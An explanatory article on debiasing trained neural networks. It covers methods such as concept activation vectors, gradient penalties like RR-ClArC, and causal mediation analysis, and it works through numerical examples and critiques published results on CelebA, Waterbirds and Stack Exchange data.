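# Removing bias-linked features from a trained neural network by suppressing their gradients

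## What it means for a trained network to depend on a protected attribute

A neural network learns from examples and may pick up any pattern in them that helps predict the right answer, including patterns nobody wanted it to learn. This becomes a problem when a pattern follows a protected attribute, a property of a person, such as gender, race or age, on which a decision should not depend. One family of methods finds the features inside the trained network that carry the attribute, then trains the network a little further (fine-tunes it) so that its output stops responding to them. These methods work on gradients, which measure how fast one quantity in a network changes as another changes.

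In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. They used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and found that a visible shirt collar pushed the output towards "not blond". The collection contains many dark-haired men in suits, and only about 6% of the blond photographs in the selection showed a collar. Gender is the protected attribute here, and the collar is a proxy feature, meaning that it is correlated with gender and can stand in for it. A ResNet-18, a small standard image network, was right on 96.8% of the clean test set but only 58.3% of the test photographs with a collar. The accuracy of a VGG-16, an older design, fell less on the same data, from 93.7% to 82.8%, so the photographs alone do not determine how much a network relies on a proxy.

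### Activations and gradients

The repair methods split the network into two parts, which Dreyer and colleagues write as f(x) = f̃(a(x)). The feature extractor, a, turns the image x into a vector of numbers called activations. The head, f̃, turns the activations into a prediction. The split can be made at any layer; Dreyer and colleagues make it after the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network.

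Suppose, much too simply, that there are only two activations, one that rises with light hair and one that rises with a collar, and that the head computes

score = 2 × hair − 3 × collar

where a positive score means "blond". A blond person without a collar has activations (1, 0) and a score of 2. Put the same person in a collared shirt and the activations become (1, 1), the score drops to −1, and the answer is wrong.

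The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input: how much the result changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay put. For this head the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (2, −3). A real network has no single activation for collars, because adding a collar shifts many activations at once. That shift, written as a vector h, is the bias direction, and the slope of the output along it is the sensitivity:

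sensitivity = ∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h

In the toy network h is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is −3.

This gradient is easy to confuse with the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which has one slope for every pixel value and shows where in the picture a small change would alter the answer. Right for the Right Reasons, an older repair method, penalises the input gradient at pixels that somebody has marked as offending. People can mark a collar this way, but they can't mark a cue such as overall brightness because it has no location.

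The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the one that ordinary training uses. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers (here 2 and −3), and the loss measures how wrong the output is. Training moves each weight a small step against this gradient:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The blond person in a collar has a score of −1, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts to a 27% probability of blond hair. With the standard logarithmic loss, the gradient is then (−0.73, −0.73). A step of size 1, far larger than in real training, changes the weights to 2.73 and −2.27 and raises the photograph's score to 0.46. The same size of step on a photograph of a dark-haired man in a collar, with activations (0, 1), would instead lower the collar weight from −3 to about −3.05. When the training data contains many such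 men and few blond people in collars, the collar weight stays well below zero.

A method may involve more than one of these gradients. The gradient penalty of Dreyer and colleagues adds the squared sensitivity to the loss. It penalises a slope of the output with respect to the activations, but training still updates the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rescales this second gradient weight by weight, so that weights which contribute mostly to bias change most.

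### Measuring the dependence

The terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is bias-aligned if a rule based only on the misleading cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would misclassify it. For instance, a dark-haired man in a suit is bias-aligned, while a blond man in a suit is bias-conflicting.

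A network trained on data in which an attribute correlates with the label does not always come to depend on that attribute. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour almost always matched the digit. Networks trained to name the digit relied on colour and scored 50.3% on a test set without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for networks trained on unbiased data. Networks trained to name the colour instead scored 99.97% and did not rely on the digit. Nam and colleagues suggest that networks come to depend on a cue when it is easier to learn than the task itself. A collar is a large, high-contrast shape, so it may plausibly be an easy cue, but nobody ran that comparison for collars.

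Average accuracy can hide the damage. These counts for the hair classifier are invented:

| Group | Photographs | Output "blond" | Output "not blond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Blond men | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Other women | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Other men | 480 | 12 | 468 |

The network classifies 926 of 1,000 photographs correctly, or 92.6%. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where it does worst. Here that group is blond men, and the network classifies 8 of 20 correctly, or 40%.

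The real figures are close to the invented ones. About 94% of the blond faces in CelebA are labeled female, according to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) counts 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. A network that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. The paper's standard network was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% accurate on its worst group. It had classified at least 99.9% of that group correctly during training, so the weakness showed only on new faces.

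Worst-group accuracy is also limited because it depends on who is in the worst group at test time. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one earlier method's score fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds as independence between the prediction and the protected attribute among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no task, this means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate must both match across genders. The classifier in the table fails on both counts. Its true positive rate, the share of blond people it labels "blond", is 90% for women and 40% for men. Its false positive rate, the share of other people it labels "blond", is 10% for women and 2.5% for men.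 A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still be inaccurate. For example, a network that ignored the photograph and picked either answer with equal probability would satisfy it with a worst-group accuracy of about 50%.

### Why people repair a trained network

Photographs have no gender column to delete, so developers cannot stop a network from depending on gender by withholding that attribute. Cropping out every shirt would still leave beards, make-up and hair length, which also correlate with gender.

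When the protected attribute is a column in the data, deleting it often achieves little. Hardt and colleagues dismiss this approach, "fairness through unawareness", because other features encode the attribute redundantly. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that many features, each only slightly correlated with gender, can together predict it accurately. If a classifier was using the deleted column, retraining it without that column will tend to produce essentially the same function, with the remaining features as a substitute.

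In a recent audit, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tested how well other features can substitute for gender. They removed gender from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained models to predict it from the remaining data. The best model reached an AUC of 0.65, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen pair of one woman and one man correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Age and marital status helped most. The credit models themselves had nearly ideal scores on standard fairness measures, including equalized odds. An AUC of 0.65 is modest, and predicting gender from the inputs shows that a credit model could use gender indirectly, but doesn't show that the credit decisions depend on it. Navya and colleagues therefore go too far in treating these results as proof of hidden discrimination.

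Retraining on better data is the more thorough fix, but it often isn't feasible. Yan and colleagues, who work on medical images, note that the original training data are often inaccessible and that training from scratch is expensive. Biases also tend to be discovered late. Dreyer and colleagues rely on explanation tools that examine a network after training, when cleaning the data would mean either discarding part of it or doing a lot of manual work, followed by a full retraining. Fine-tuning requires less data and less training. Yan and colleagues use a separate dataset no more than a quarter the size of the original and make only a few passes through it. Their approach assumes that a biased network has already learned the features it should use, alongside the ones it should not. In the toy head, the hair weight is already positive, so only the collar weight needs to change.

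### Three meanings of "removed"

People who say they have removed the bias from the hair classifier could mean that its output no longer responds to the collar, that nobody can read gender from its activations any more, or that its errors no longer fall more heavily on one gender, which is usually tested with equalized odds. The classifier can meet any one of these criteria while failing the other two.

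Setting the collar weight in the head to zero stops the output from depending on collars. But the feature extractor is unchanged, so a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) could still use the collar activation to predict gender well. The error rates may also stay unequal. If the hair activation developed mostly on blond women, it may respond less reliably to blond men.

Now leave the head alone and rescale the activations, separately for women and for men, until both genders have exactly the same distribution of activation vectors. No probe can do better than guess. But the head still multiplies the collar activation by −3, so a collar still lowers a man's score relative to other men's. Equal error rates are out of reach too, for a reason that has nothing to do with collars. In the table 40% of the women are blond and 4% of the men, while the output must now be "blond" equally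 often for both. Say that it is "blond" for 100 of the 500 women and 100 of the 500 men. If both genders shared a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, then

200t + 300f = 100 and 20t + 480f = 100

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 180(t − f) = 0, so t equals f, and the network outputs "blond" equally often whatever colour the hair is. *Classification* contains the general proof that when a yes-or-no label is correlated with the attribute, no useful output can both be independent of the attribute and satisfy equalized odds.

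The remaining case involves no change to the network. Hardt and colleagues showed how to equalise error rates after training by applying a different threshold to the score for each group, with some randomness where thresholds alone are not enough. If the threshold for men is lowered until the output is "blond" for 18 of the 20 blond men, it also becomes "blond" for 48 of the 480 other men. Both genders then have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, while average accuracy falls from 92.6% to 90%. The network still relies on the collar as much as before, and gender is just as easy to read from its internal features.

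A stricter kind of unreadability does guarantee equal error rates. Gender must be unreadable from the activations among blond people alone, and also among everyone else alone. The head uses only the activations, so it then cannot treat the genders differently within a hair colour. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) link invariance within each class to the standard fairness criteria, and also ask whether such invariance is desirable.

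Elazar and Goldberg (2018) argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that when the data are balanced across label and attribute, it is enough for the attribute to be unreadable, though they warned that achieving this is "far from trivial". Even with balanced data, however, an attribute that cannot be read from the output can still affect the error rates. Suppose the four combinations of gender and hair colour are equally common, and a network that classifies hair as blond or not is right about every woman and wrong about every man. Its output is "blond" for half of each gender, so the output alone does not reveal gender, yet the error rate is 0% for women and 100% for men. Among people with the same hair colour, the output does reveal gender, which is why later work measures this conditional leakage separately.

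In trained networks, too, how easily a protected attribute can be read does not always indicate how unequal the errors are. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared eight training methods on text, including one that deliberately gives the classifier the protected attribute. On tweets, an attacker could recover the writers' dialect group from that network's activations every time, yet its fairness score, which drops as true positive rates diverge, was 90.1, against 61.2 for an untreated network. On short biographies, another method cut the attacker's success at recovering gender from 98.0% to 76.3%, but the fairness score fell slightly, from 85.1 to 84.3. The paper also reports correlations of 0.072 and −0.222 between representational and empirical fairness. These correlations rest on simulated samples fitted to five runs of each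 method, so the individual counterexamples are better evidence.

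## How the bias-linked features are found

The toy head had a single activation for collars, so its bias direction was obvious. A real layer has hundreds of activations, none labeled with what it represents, and correcting the wrong direction can leave the bias in place. Methods for finding the right direction differ mainly in the labeling they require. Some need examples labeled for the attribute or a proxy, while others use only the ordinary task labels or text that people have written about themselves.

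### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a bias direction estimated from examples labelled as having or lacking the feature. For collars, a developer gathers photographs with and without a collar, runs them through the feature extractor, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights are the CAV. Most people use a support vector machine, which puts the boundary where the gap between the sets is widest. Ridge, lasso and logistic regression are common alternatives.

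This sounds reasonable, but the weights of a good classifier can point well away from the true direction. Training rewards the classifier for separating the two sets, so it puts weight on any activation that helps, whether or not collars affect that activation. Suppose there are two activations. Let t be 1 for a photograph with a collar and 0 otherwise, and let n be noise that has nothing to do with collars, such as lighting:

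a₁ = t + n

a₂ = n

Adding a collar raises a₁ by 1 and doesn't change a₂, so the true direction is (1, 0). The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because a₁ − a₂ equals t exactly. It uses a₂ only to cancel the noise. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here the vectors are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

An error of that size could make a repair fail. A head with weights (1, 1) has a slope of zero along (1, −1), so a penalty on that direction wouldn't change it, even though its output rises by 1 whenever a collar appears. The penalty would apply to a head with weights (0, 1), even though that head doesn't respond to collars.

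Brain researchers have the same problem when they interpret prediction models. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a nearly identical example, with two brain connections that get equal weights although one of them is pure noise. The standard correction replaces the weights with covariances. Dreyer and colleagues use this idea for their signal-CAV:

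h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

The sum runs over the labelled examples, and ā and t̄ are the average activation vector and the average label. An activation gets a large entry in h if it tends to be high when the feature is present. In the example, a₂ is unrelated to t, so given enough data its entry is zero and h points along (1, 0).

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that, for yes-or-no labels, the signal-CAV is the average activation vector with the feature minus the average without it. They also prove that rescaling affects the two kinds of CAV in opposite ways. Multiplying one activation by a thousand also multiplies the shift a collar causes in it, and therefore that entry of the signal-CAV, by a thousand, but it divides the corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by a thousand.

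Checking a CAV requires comparing the network's activations for the same image with and without the feature. Dreyer and colleagues made such pairs by hiding a text message in the pixel values of skin photographs, brightening X-rays of hands, and stamping a time on everyday photographs. They then measured the cosine between each CAV and the change in activations. In a VGG-16, the signal-CAVs had cosines above 0.9 with the average change, while the CAVs from classifier weights stayed below 0.6. Cosines with the changes for individual images were lower, partly because some edits, such as a black timestamp on a dark background, have little effect.

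Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 on three datasets. The signal-CAV was closer to the true direction at every layer, even though the classifier weights detected the feature more accurately. A CAV's accuracy at detecting a feature is therefore a poor guide to how closely it matches the feature's true direction.

The evidence is weaker for the collar because Dreyer and colleagues relied on heatmaps for CelebA instead of measuring the true direction. The heatmaps show which pixels contribute to the activation along each CAV, and the signal-CAV's heatmap highlighted the collar best. But on the three edited datasets, the heatmaps looked equally good for every kind of CAV, including the badly aligned ones.

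The signal-CAV also has a weakness that artificial edits are unlikely to expose. Covariance cancels noise unrelated to the label, but it keeps anything correlated with the label. Suppose that 90% of the people with collars are men, compared with 40% of the people without, and that half of the men in each group have beards. Then 45% of the first group and 20% of the second have beards, and an activation that is 1 for a beard gets an entry of 0.25 in the "collar" direction, next to an entry of 1 for the collar. One such activation changes the direction little, but sixteen of them bring the cosine with the true collar direction back down to 0.71. A developer who wants to suppress gender cues in general might want to include beards, but the resulting vector is no longer a collar direction. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated directions to future work.

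### A separate encoder for each attribute

Developers with labels for several attributes can also train a separate network for each one. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, did this for a network that classifies the gender of the person in a CelebA photograph. Gender is the task here, and the misleading cues are lipstick and heavy make-up. One encoder learns to predict lipstick from the image and another learns to predict heavy make-up. The activations just before each encoder's output form a vector b that represents the cue. During training, the head receives the main network's activations with these vectors added:

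a′ = a + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂

The α's are positive and sum to 1, with more weight on whichever b points in a more similar direction to a. Dwivedi and colleagues expect this to make the classifier recognise the cues and discount them. They then freeze the encoders and keep only the part of each b that is perpendicular to a:

l = b − (a·b / |a|²) a

The fine-tuning stage uses this residual l as the bias direction and penalises gradients along it. Unlike a CAV, which is a single direction for the whole dataset, l is different for every photograph.

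The subtraction can turn a correct direction into a wrong one. In the toy network, the blond person in a collar has activations (1, 1). If an encoder has found exactly the right direction, (0, 1), then a·b is 1, |a|² is 2, and l is (−½, ½), which is 45 degrees off. A head with equal weights on hair and collar has no slope along l, so it would not be penalized.

It is also unclear whether b matches the shift that lipstick causes in the main network's activations. The encoder that produces b is trained to predict lipstick, which doesn't require such a match. The head applies the same weights to a and b, which gives them something in common, but Dwivedi and colleagues did not test the match. They instead report accuracy on bias-conflicting photographs for lipstick, which was 94.5%, against 89.1% for standard training. BAdd, an earlier method that adds bias features during training but has no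 gradient penalty, reached 93.0% in the same comparison, so most of the gain may have little to do with the direction of l.

### Searching the network's mistakes

Attribute labels are often missing, and sometimes nobody knows which attribute to label. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) needs only the task labels and a set of images that includes some the network gets wrong. It doesn't change the network's weights.

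Their method starts by breaking the activations into parts. For the output "blond", they collect the images that the network labels blond, cut them into patches, and record the activations for each patch at a layer where no activation is negative. They then approximate this table of activations, A, as the product of two smaller tables that also contain no negative numbers:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, a pattern of activations that recurs across patches, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. Concepts can only be added together, not subtracted, so each one tends to correspond to something a person can see, such as hair or sky. For faces, Vitry and colleagues extract ten concepts per class.

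Next they take each misclassified image and compute the change in activations that would push the output towards the right answer:

a′ = a − d ∇ₐL

This resembles a training step, but it changes the activations, not the weights. The step size d is very large (20,000) because the scores became more reliable as d increased, until their reliability levelled off. After the step, the method removes any negative values and determines which concepts are present in a′ compared with a.

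A blond man whom the network labels "not blond" does have blond hair. If the step adds a concept, it is probably something the network associates with blond people and this man lacks, such as long hair. For a dark-haired woman labelled "blond", the step should take the long hair away. The bias score averages the two tendencies:

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN is the increase, after the step, in the share of false negatives that contain the concept, and E_FP is the decrease in the share of false positives that contain it. In an invented example, "long hair" is present in 20 of 100 missed blond people before the step and in 85 after it, so E_FN is 0.65. Among 50 people wrongly labelled blond, it is present in 45 before and 20 after, so E_FP is 0.50. The score is 0.575, just above the 0.55 cut-off that Vitry and colleagues use to flag a concept as biased.

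The cut-off was chosen using Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. For concepts scoring above 0.55, the patches that activated them most were on average more than 80% background. The cut-off is less dependable on coloured digits, where concepts reliably correspond to colour only at scores of about 0.7 or higher. Networks trained on digits without a colour bias still had between one and two flagged concepts on average. Suppressing these wrongly flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of audit images and to 75.5% with another.

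On CelebA the flagged concepts matched gender only weakly. Vitry and colleagues measured the match with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for unrelated yes-or-no variables and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.163 for flagged concepts and 0.124 for the rest, and no concept exceeded 0.4. On Waterbirds the averages were 0.389 and 0.154. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread across a face, so no single patch can capture it, and that the method finds local proxies such as lips, eye make-up and hairlines.

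To test whether the flagged concepts matter, they subtracted them from the activations at test time and rescaled the result to its original length. As a control, they subtracted the same number of randomly chosen concepts. These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Images | Nothing suppressed | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
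| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |
| Coloured digits (biased audit set) | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 23.0 ± 12.5 | 11.1 ± 9.5 |

The Waterbirds result is convincing. On CelebA, the 10.4-point gain over the untouched network looks real, but the random control varied too much to show that the choice of concepts was responsible. Suppression made results worse on the digits, perhaps because colour and shape are so entangled there that removing one damages the other.

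Reasoning from the network's mistakes can also flag a feature the network should use. If the network misses a blond person because the hair is dim or only slightly blond, the step would flag blond hair itself. Something like this may have happened on CelebA. One concept flagged for "blond" consists of patches of long blond hair, and Vitry and colleagues concede that colour and shape occur together in those patches. Another, flagged for "not blond", contains only dark hair.

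### Directions from what people write about themselves

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use a different substitute for labels. Their networks predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, is helpful. The prediction should not depend on the author's gender, country or reputation. The substitute is the short "About me" text that many authors have written, which may mention a job, a university or a native language.

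A language model turns each question and answer into a vector x and each profile into a vector p. (Both are centred in the simplest version of the theory.) The method then computes how every entry of x varies with every entry of p:

Ω = (1/n) Σ x pᵀ

A singular value decomposition of Ω ranks the directions in x by how strongly they vary with the profiles. Shao and colleagues remove the top 50 directions from x and train a small classifier on the remainder. This is concept erasure, which transforms the activations, but a gradient penalty could in principle use the same directions.

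The gap in true positive rates between groups was measured and averaged over three language models. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the profile method reduced the country gap from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. Removing directions found with actual country labels left a gap of 3.4 points, and removing 50 random directions left 10.8. On the site about English usage, the profile method reduced the country gap only from 10.1 to 9.4 points.

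The results for gender are much less impressive:

| Site | Gender gap before | Profile directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Super User | 11.6 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| English | 9.9 | 9.5 | 11.7 |

On Super User, where the gap was largest, the profile directions did only slightly better than random ones. The gender labels used for this evaluation are also rough, because Shao and colleagues inferred them by matching display names against a list of baby names.

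In these results, the profile method removes 50 directions, while the method based on explicit labels removes only as many as the attribute's categories provide, so a larger reduction in bias doesn't necessarily mean that a method identifies bias-linked directions more accurately. Profiles also contain information unrelated to protected attributes. A C# programmer, for example, is likely to mention C# in both the profile and the answers, and that overlap will produce a strong direction unrelated to country or gender. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the answers can vary with both the profiles and the attribute even when the profiles and the attribute are unrelated to each other. They confirmed that the profiles carry information about the attributes, which makes the approach plausible but doesn't show which of the 50 directions are related to those attributes.

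### Rare paths through the network

Other methods look for particular neurons and connections instead of a direction across a whole layer. *FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) traces the path through the network from each training example to its output. It uses small networks and tables of personal data, such as census records.

For each example, the method records how far every neuron's activation departs from its average. It then works backwards from the output, keeping the connections that contribute most to a neuron's value until they account for a set share of it. If the value is 6 and the share is 80%, the contributions must exceed 4.8, so the method would keep both of two incoming connections that contribute 3 each. It repeats this for the neurons at the other end of those connections until it reaches the inputs. The connections it has kept form the example's path.

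Gao and colleagues treat rare paths as biased. In their illustration, 40 examples follow four paths, with 25, 10, 3 and 2 examples each. The threshold is 30% of the most common path's count, or 7.5 examples, so the paths with 3 and 2 examples count as biased, as do the five examples that follow them. The method then retrains the network, applying dropout (which switches off random neurons) only to those five examples, so that the network has to use a wider range of features.

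On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the difference between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions fell from 0.341 to 0.013. When Gao and colleagues picked the same number of examples at random, the difference was 0.325, so the selection mattered. On census data, the difference between genders fell from 0.079 to 0.020. The difference hardly changed on a credit dataset with only 600 records, from 0.048 to 0.047, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Accuracy on COMPAS also rose from 62.1% to 79.9%, which they attribute to less overfitting. A jump that large suggests the original network was poorly trained, and some of the improvement in fairness may come from training it better.

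The method's weak point is its assumption that biased paths are rare. Gao and colleagues argue that a network relying on biased features for many examples would be inaccurate, but networks learn misleading cues because those cues usually give the right answer. In the invented hair table, 480 of the 1,000 photographs show men who are not blond, and a path that uses the collar to classify them would be one of the most common in the network. The rare paths might belong to the blond men instead. The method selects paths without using the protected attribute, so it can't distinguish paths that are unfair from paths that are rare only because few people in the data look like the person pictured.

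### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis tests a component by changing it and observing the output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), by Vig and colleagues, introduced the method to the study of gender bias in language models. Given a prompt such as "The nurse said that", a model assigns probabilities to "he" and "she" as the next word. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes those probabilities, and the analysis measures how much of the change passes through a given neuron.

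To do this, the experimenter runs the model on the "man" prompt and notes the neuron's value. Then the experimenter runs the original "nurse" prompt again, but forces that one neuron to take the noted value. If y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", the neuron's indirect effect is

indirect effect = average of (y with the neuron changed / y with nothing changed − 1)

For example, if y is 0.20 for the nurse prompt and rises to 0.25 when the neuron is set to the value it takes for "man", the effect for that prompt is 0.25/0.20 − 1 = 0.25. The neuron's effect is the average over many prompts. Changing the prompt while holding the neuron at its original value gives the direct effect, which does not pass through the neuron.

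According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), Vig and colleagues found that the effects were sparse and concentrated in a small part of the network. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the same analysis to versions of the language model GPT-2, including some fine-tuned to reduce bias. The neurons with the strongest effects were in the first two layers, counting the word embeddings as a layer, and these layers also changed most during fine-tuning. The most important attention heads, the components that move information between words, were in different layers in different models, so a map of the heads in one model is of little use for another.

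Mediation can also guide a repair. Sae Lim, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Natural Language Understanding*, studied a misleading cue that has nothing to do with people. The language model BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, tended to answer yes when the sentences shared many words. Swapping a single word can't remove that cue, so they averaged the activations over 115 examples with very high word overlap, set one neuron at a time to its average value, and measured the effect on the output.

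The largest effects were in the last layers, far from where *What Changed?* found gender in GPT-2. This may be because a gender association can attach to a single word, while word overlap requires comparing two sentences, or because the models differ. A developer therefore can't assume that bias is at a particular depth.

Sae Lim and colleagues then switched off the 700 neurons with the largest effects. Accuracy on HANS, a test set in which word overlap often misleads, rose from 59.35% to 64.05%. Switching off 700 random neurons gave 59.27%, which is good evidence that the analysis had found the right ones. But some of the improvement came from answering "no" more often. On one type of HANS example, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 59.6% where the right answer was "no" and fell from 95.0% to 85.5% where it was "yes". The same procedure slightly reduced accuracy on harder fact-checking tests, in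 one case from 54.8% to 53.6%. The measured effect kept growing until about 10,000 neurons had been changed together, so the 700 neurons accounted for only part of it.

### Encoded or used

A network can encode an attribute without using it. The toy network does this once its collar weight is zero, and a CAV would still find the collar direction. Bias encoders learn their cues from images and labels, and Shao and colleagues derive their directions from the answers and the profiles. None of these methods is enough by itself to show that the prediction depends on the features it locates.

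For a CAV, the sensitivity tests whether the network's output depends on the feature. The TCAV score, a common summary, is the share of examples containing the feature for which the sensitivity is positive. A score near 0.5 means that the feature has no consistent influence, while 0 or 1 means that it always pushes the output the same way. Pahde and colleagues checked this test on drawings of artificial birds. A single part, such as the wing or the beak, defined each class and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use that part. Signal-CAVs showed the maximum possible dependence in a VGG-16 and an EfficientNet-B0, while CAVs from classifier weights understated it. Both kinds gave perfect scores for a ResNet-18.

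A wrong direction can also make a classifier seem sensitive to a feature it ignores. In a two-dimensional experiment, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier that did not respond to the feature at all. The signal-CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but the classifier-weight CAV gave values that changed with the angle of the noise.

Vitry and colleagues' score involves the network's decision because the gradient passes through the head, and their suppression experiment tests whether removing the concepts changes the predictions. It remains uncertain whether the concepts represent gender. FairNeuron has a similar gap, since its paths lead to the output but nothing links them to the attribute.

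In mediation, the change from "nurse" to "man" specifies the attribute, and the change in the output shows that the model uses the neuron. The method needs a suitable pair of inputs, which is easier to get with words than with faces. A researcher could paste a collar onto a photograph and compare the activations, much as Pahde and colleagues pasted sticking plasters onto pictures of skin, but no simple edit changes a person's apparent gender and leaves everything else the same.

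## Penalising the output's sensitivity to a bias direction

The most direct way to use a bias direction is a gradient penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the square of the output's sensitivity to that direction. Training then reduces this sensitivity along with the network's errors. Published penalties differ in which quantity they differentiate, and that choice can determine whether the penalty has much effect on a network that relies on the bias to make confident predictions.

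### Penalising marked inputs

The idea comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Since 1992 researchers had known that penalising the gradient at every input can improve accuracy on new data. Ross and colleagues penalised it only at inputs that somebody had marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

L = −Σₙ log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

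The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, and the last is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if input d of example n should not matter and 0 otherwise, pₖ is the probability of class k, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients at the relevant inputs instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

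Ross and colleagues tested the method on small networks with two hidden layers, using images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. When the penalty was applied to the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same design reaches on normal digits. Ross and colleagues used the penalty from the start of training and froze no weights. Dreyer and colleagues later used the same approach to fine-tune networks that already had a bias.

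Ross and colleagues differentiate the sum of the log-probabilities because it worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. If s is the score and p is the probability of the first class, the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of s, so it is close to zero whenever the network is confident. The slope of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the slope of s, so it is nearly as large as the slope of s when the network is confident. The factor 1 − 2p is zero only at p = ½, where the network is undecided.

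λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which here usually contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss, and found that a tenfold error made little difference. If λ₁ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

### Moving the penalty to the activations

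Dreyer and colleagues call their version RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation. It replaces the marked pixels with a bias direction h, which they estimate as a CAV:

L = L_task + λ (∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h)²

The expression in brackets is the sensitivity. In the toy hair classifier it is −3, so the penalty is 9λ. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the penalty alone moves the collar weight from −3 to −2.4, then to −1.92, and on towards zero. It doesn't change the hair weight, so for a linear head RR-ClArC is weight decay in a single direction.

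The task loss counteracts the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tune on the original training set, which still contains many dark-haired men in collars, and training on these examples pushes the collar weight back down. The weight settles where the two effects balance, which is nearer zero for a larger λ but generally not at zero.

RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to and including the one where h was measured. If those layers changed, a collar might start to shift different activations, and h would no longer match its effect. Training updates only the head, for ten passes through the data. The head is small, with one fully connected layer after the convolutions in a ResNet-18 and three in a VGG-16. The frozen activations still contain as much information about collars as before.

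In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) instead let the earlier layers change and re-estimate the CAV at intervals. They also discard any CAV whose classifier is less than 70% accurate. This is a weak safeguard, given the earlier finding that a CAV can detect a feature accurately and still point the wrong way.

The cost of a gradient penalty comes from the extra backward pass that computes the gradient, which training must then differentiate again. Penalising inputs requires a pass through the whole network, while RR-ClArC requires one only through the head. Dreyer and colleagues timed both on four datasets. The table gives the extra time per epoch (one pass through the data) compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

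| Network | Right for the Right Reasons | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49% to 99% | 2% to 67% |
| ResNet-18 | 6% to 54% | 0% to 29% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 318% to 1,216% | 1% to 54% |

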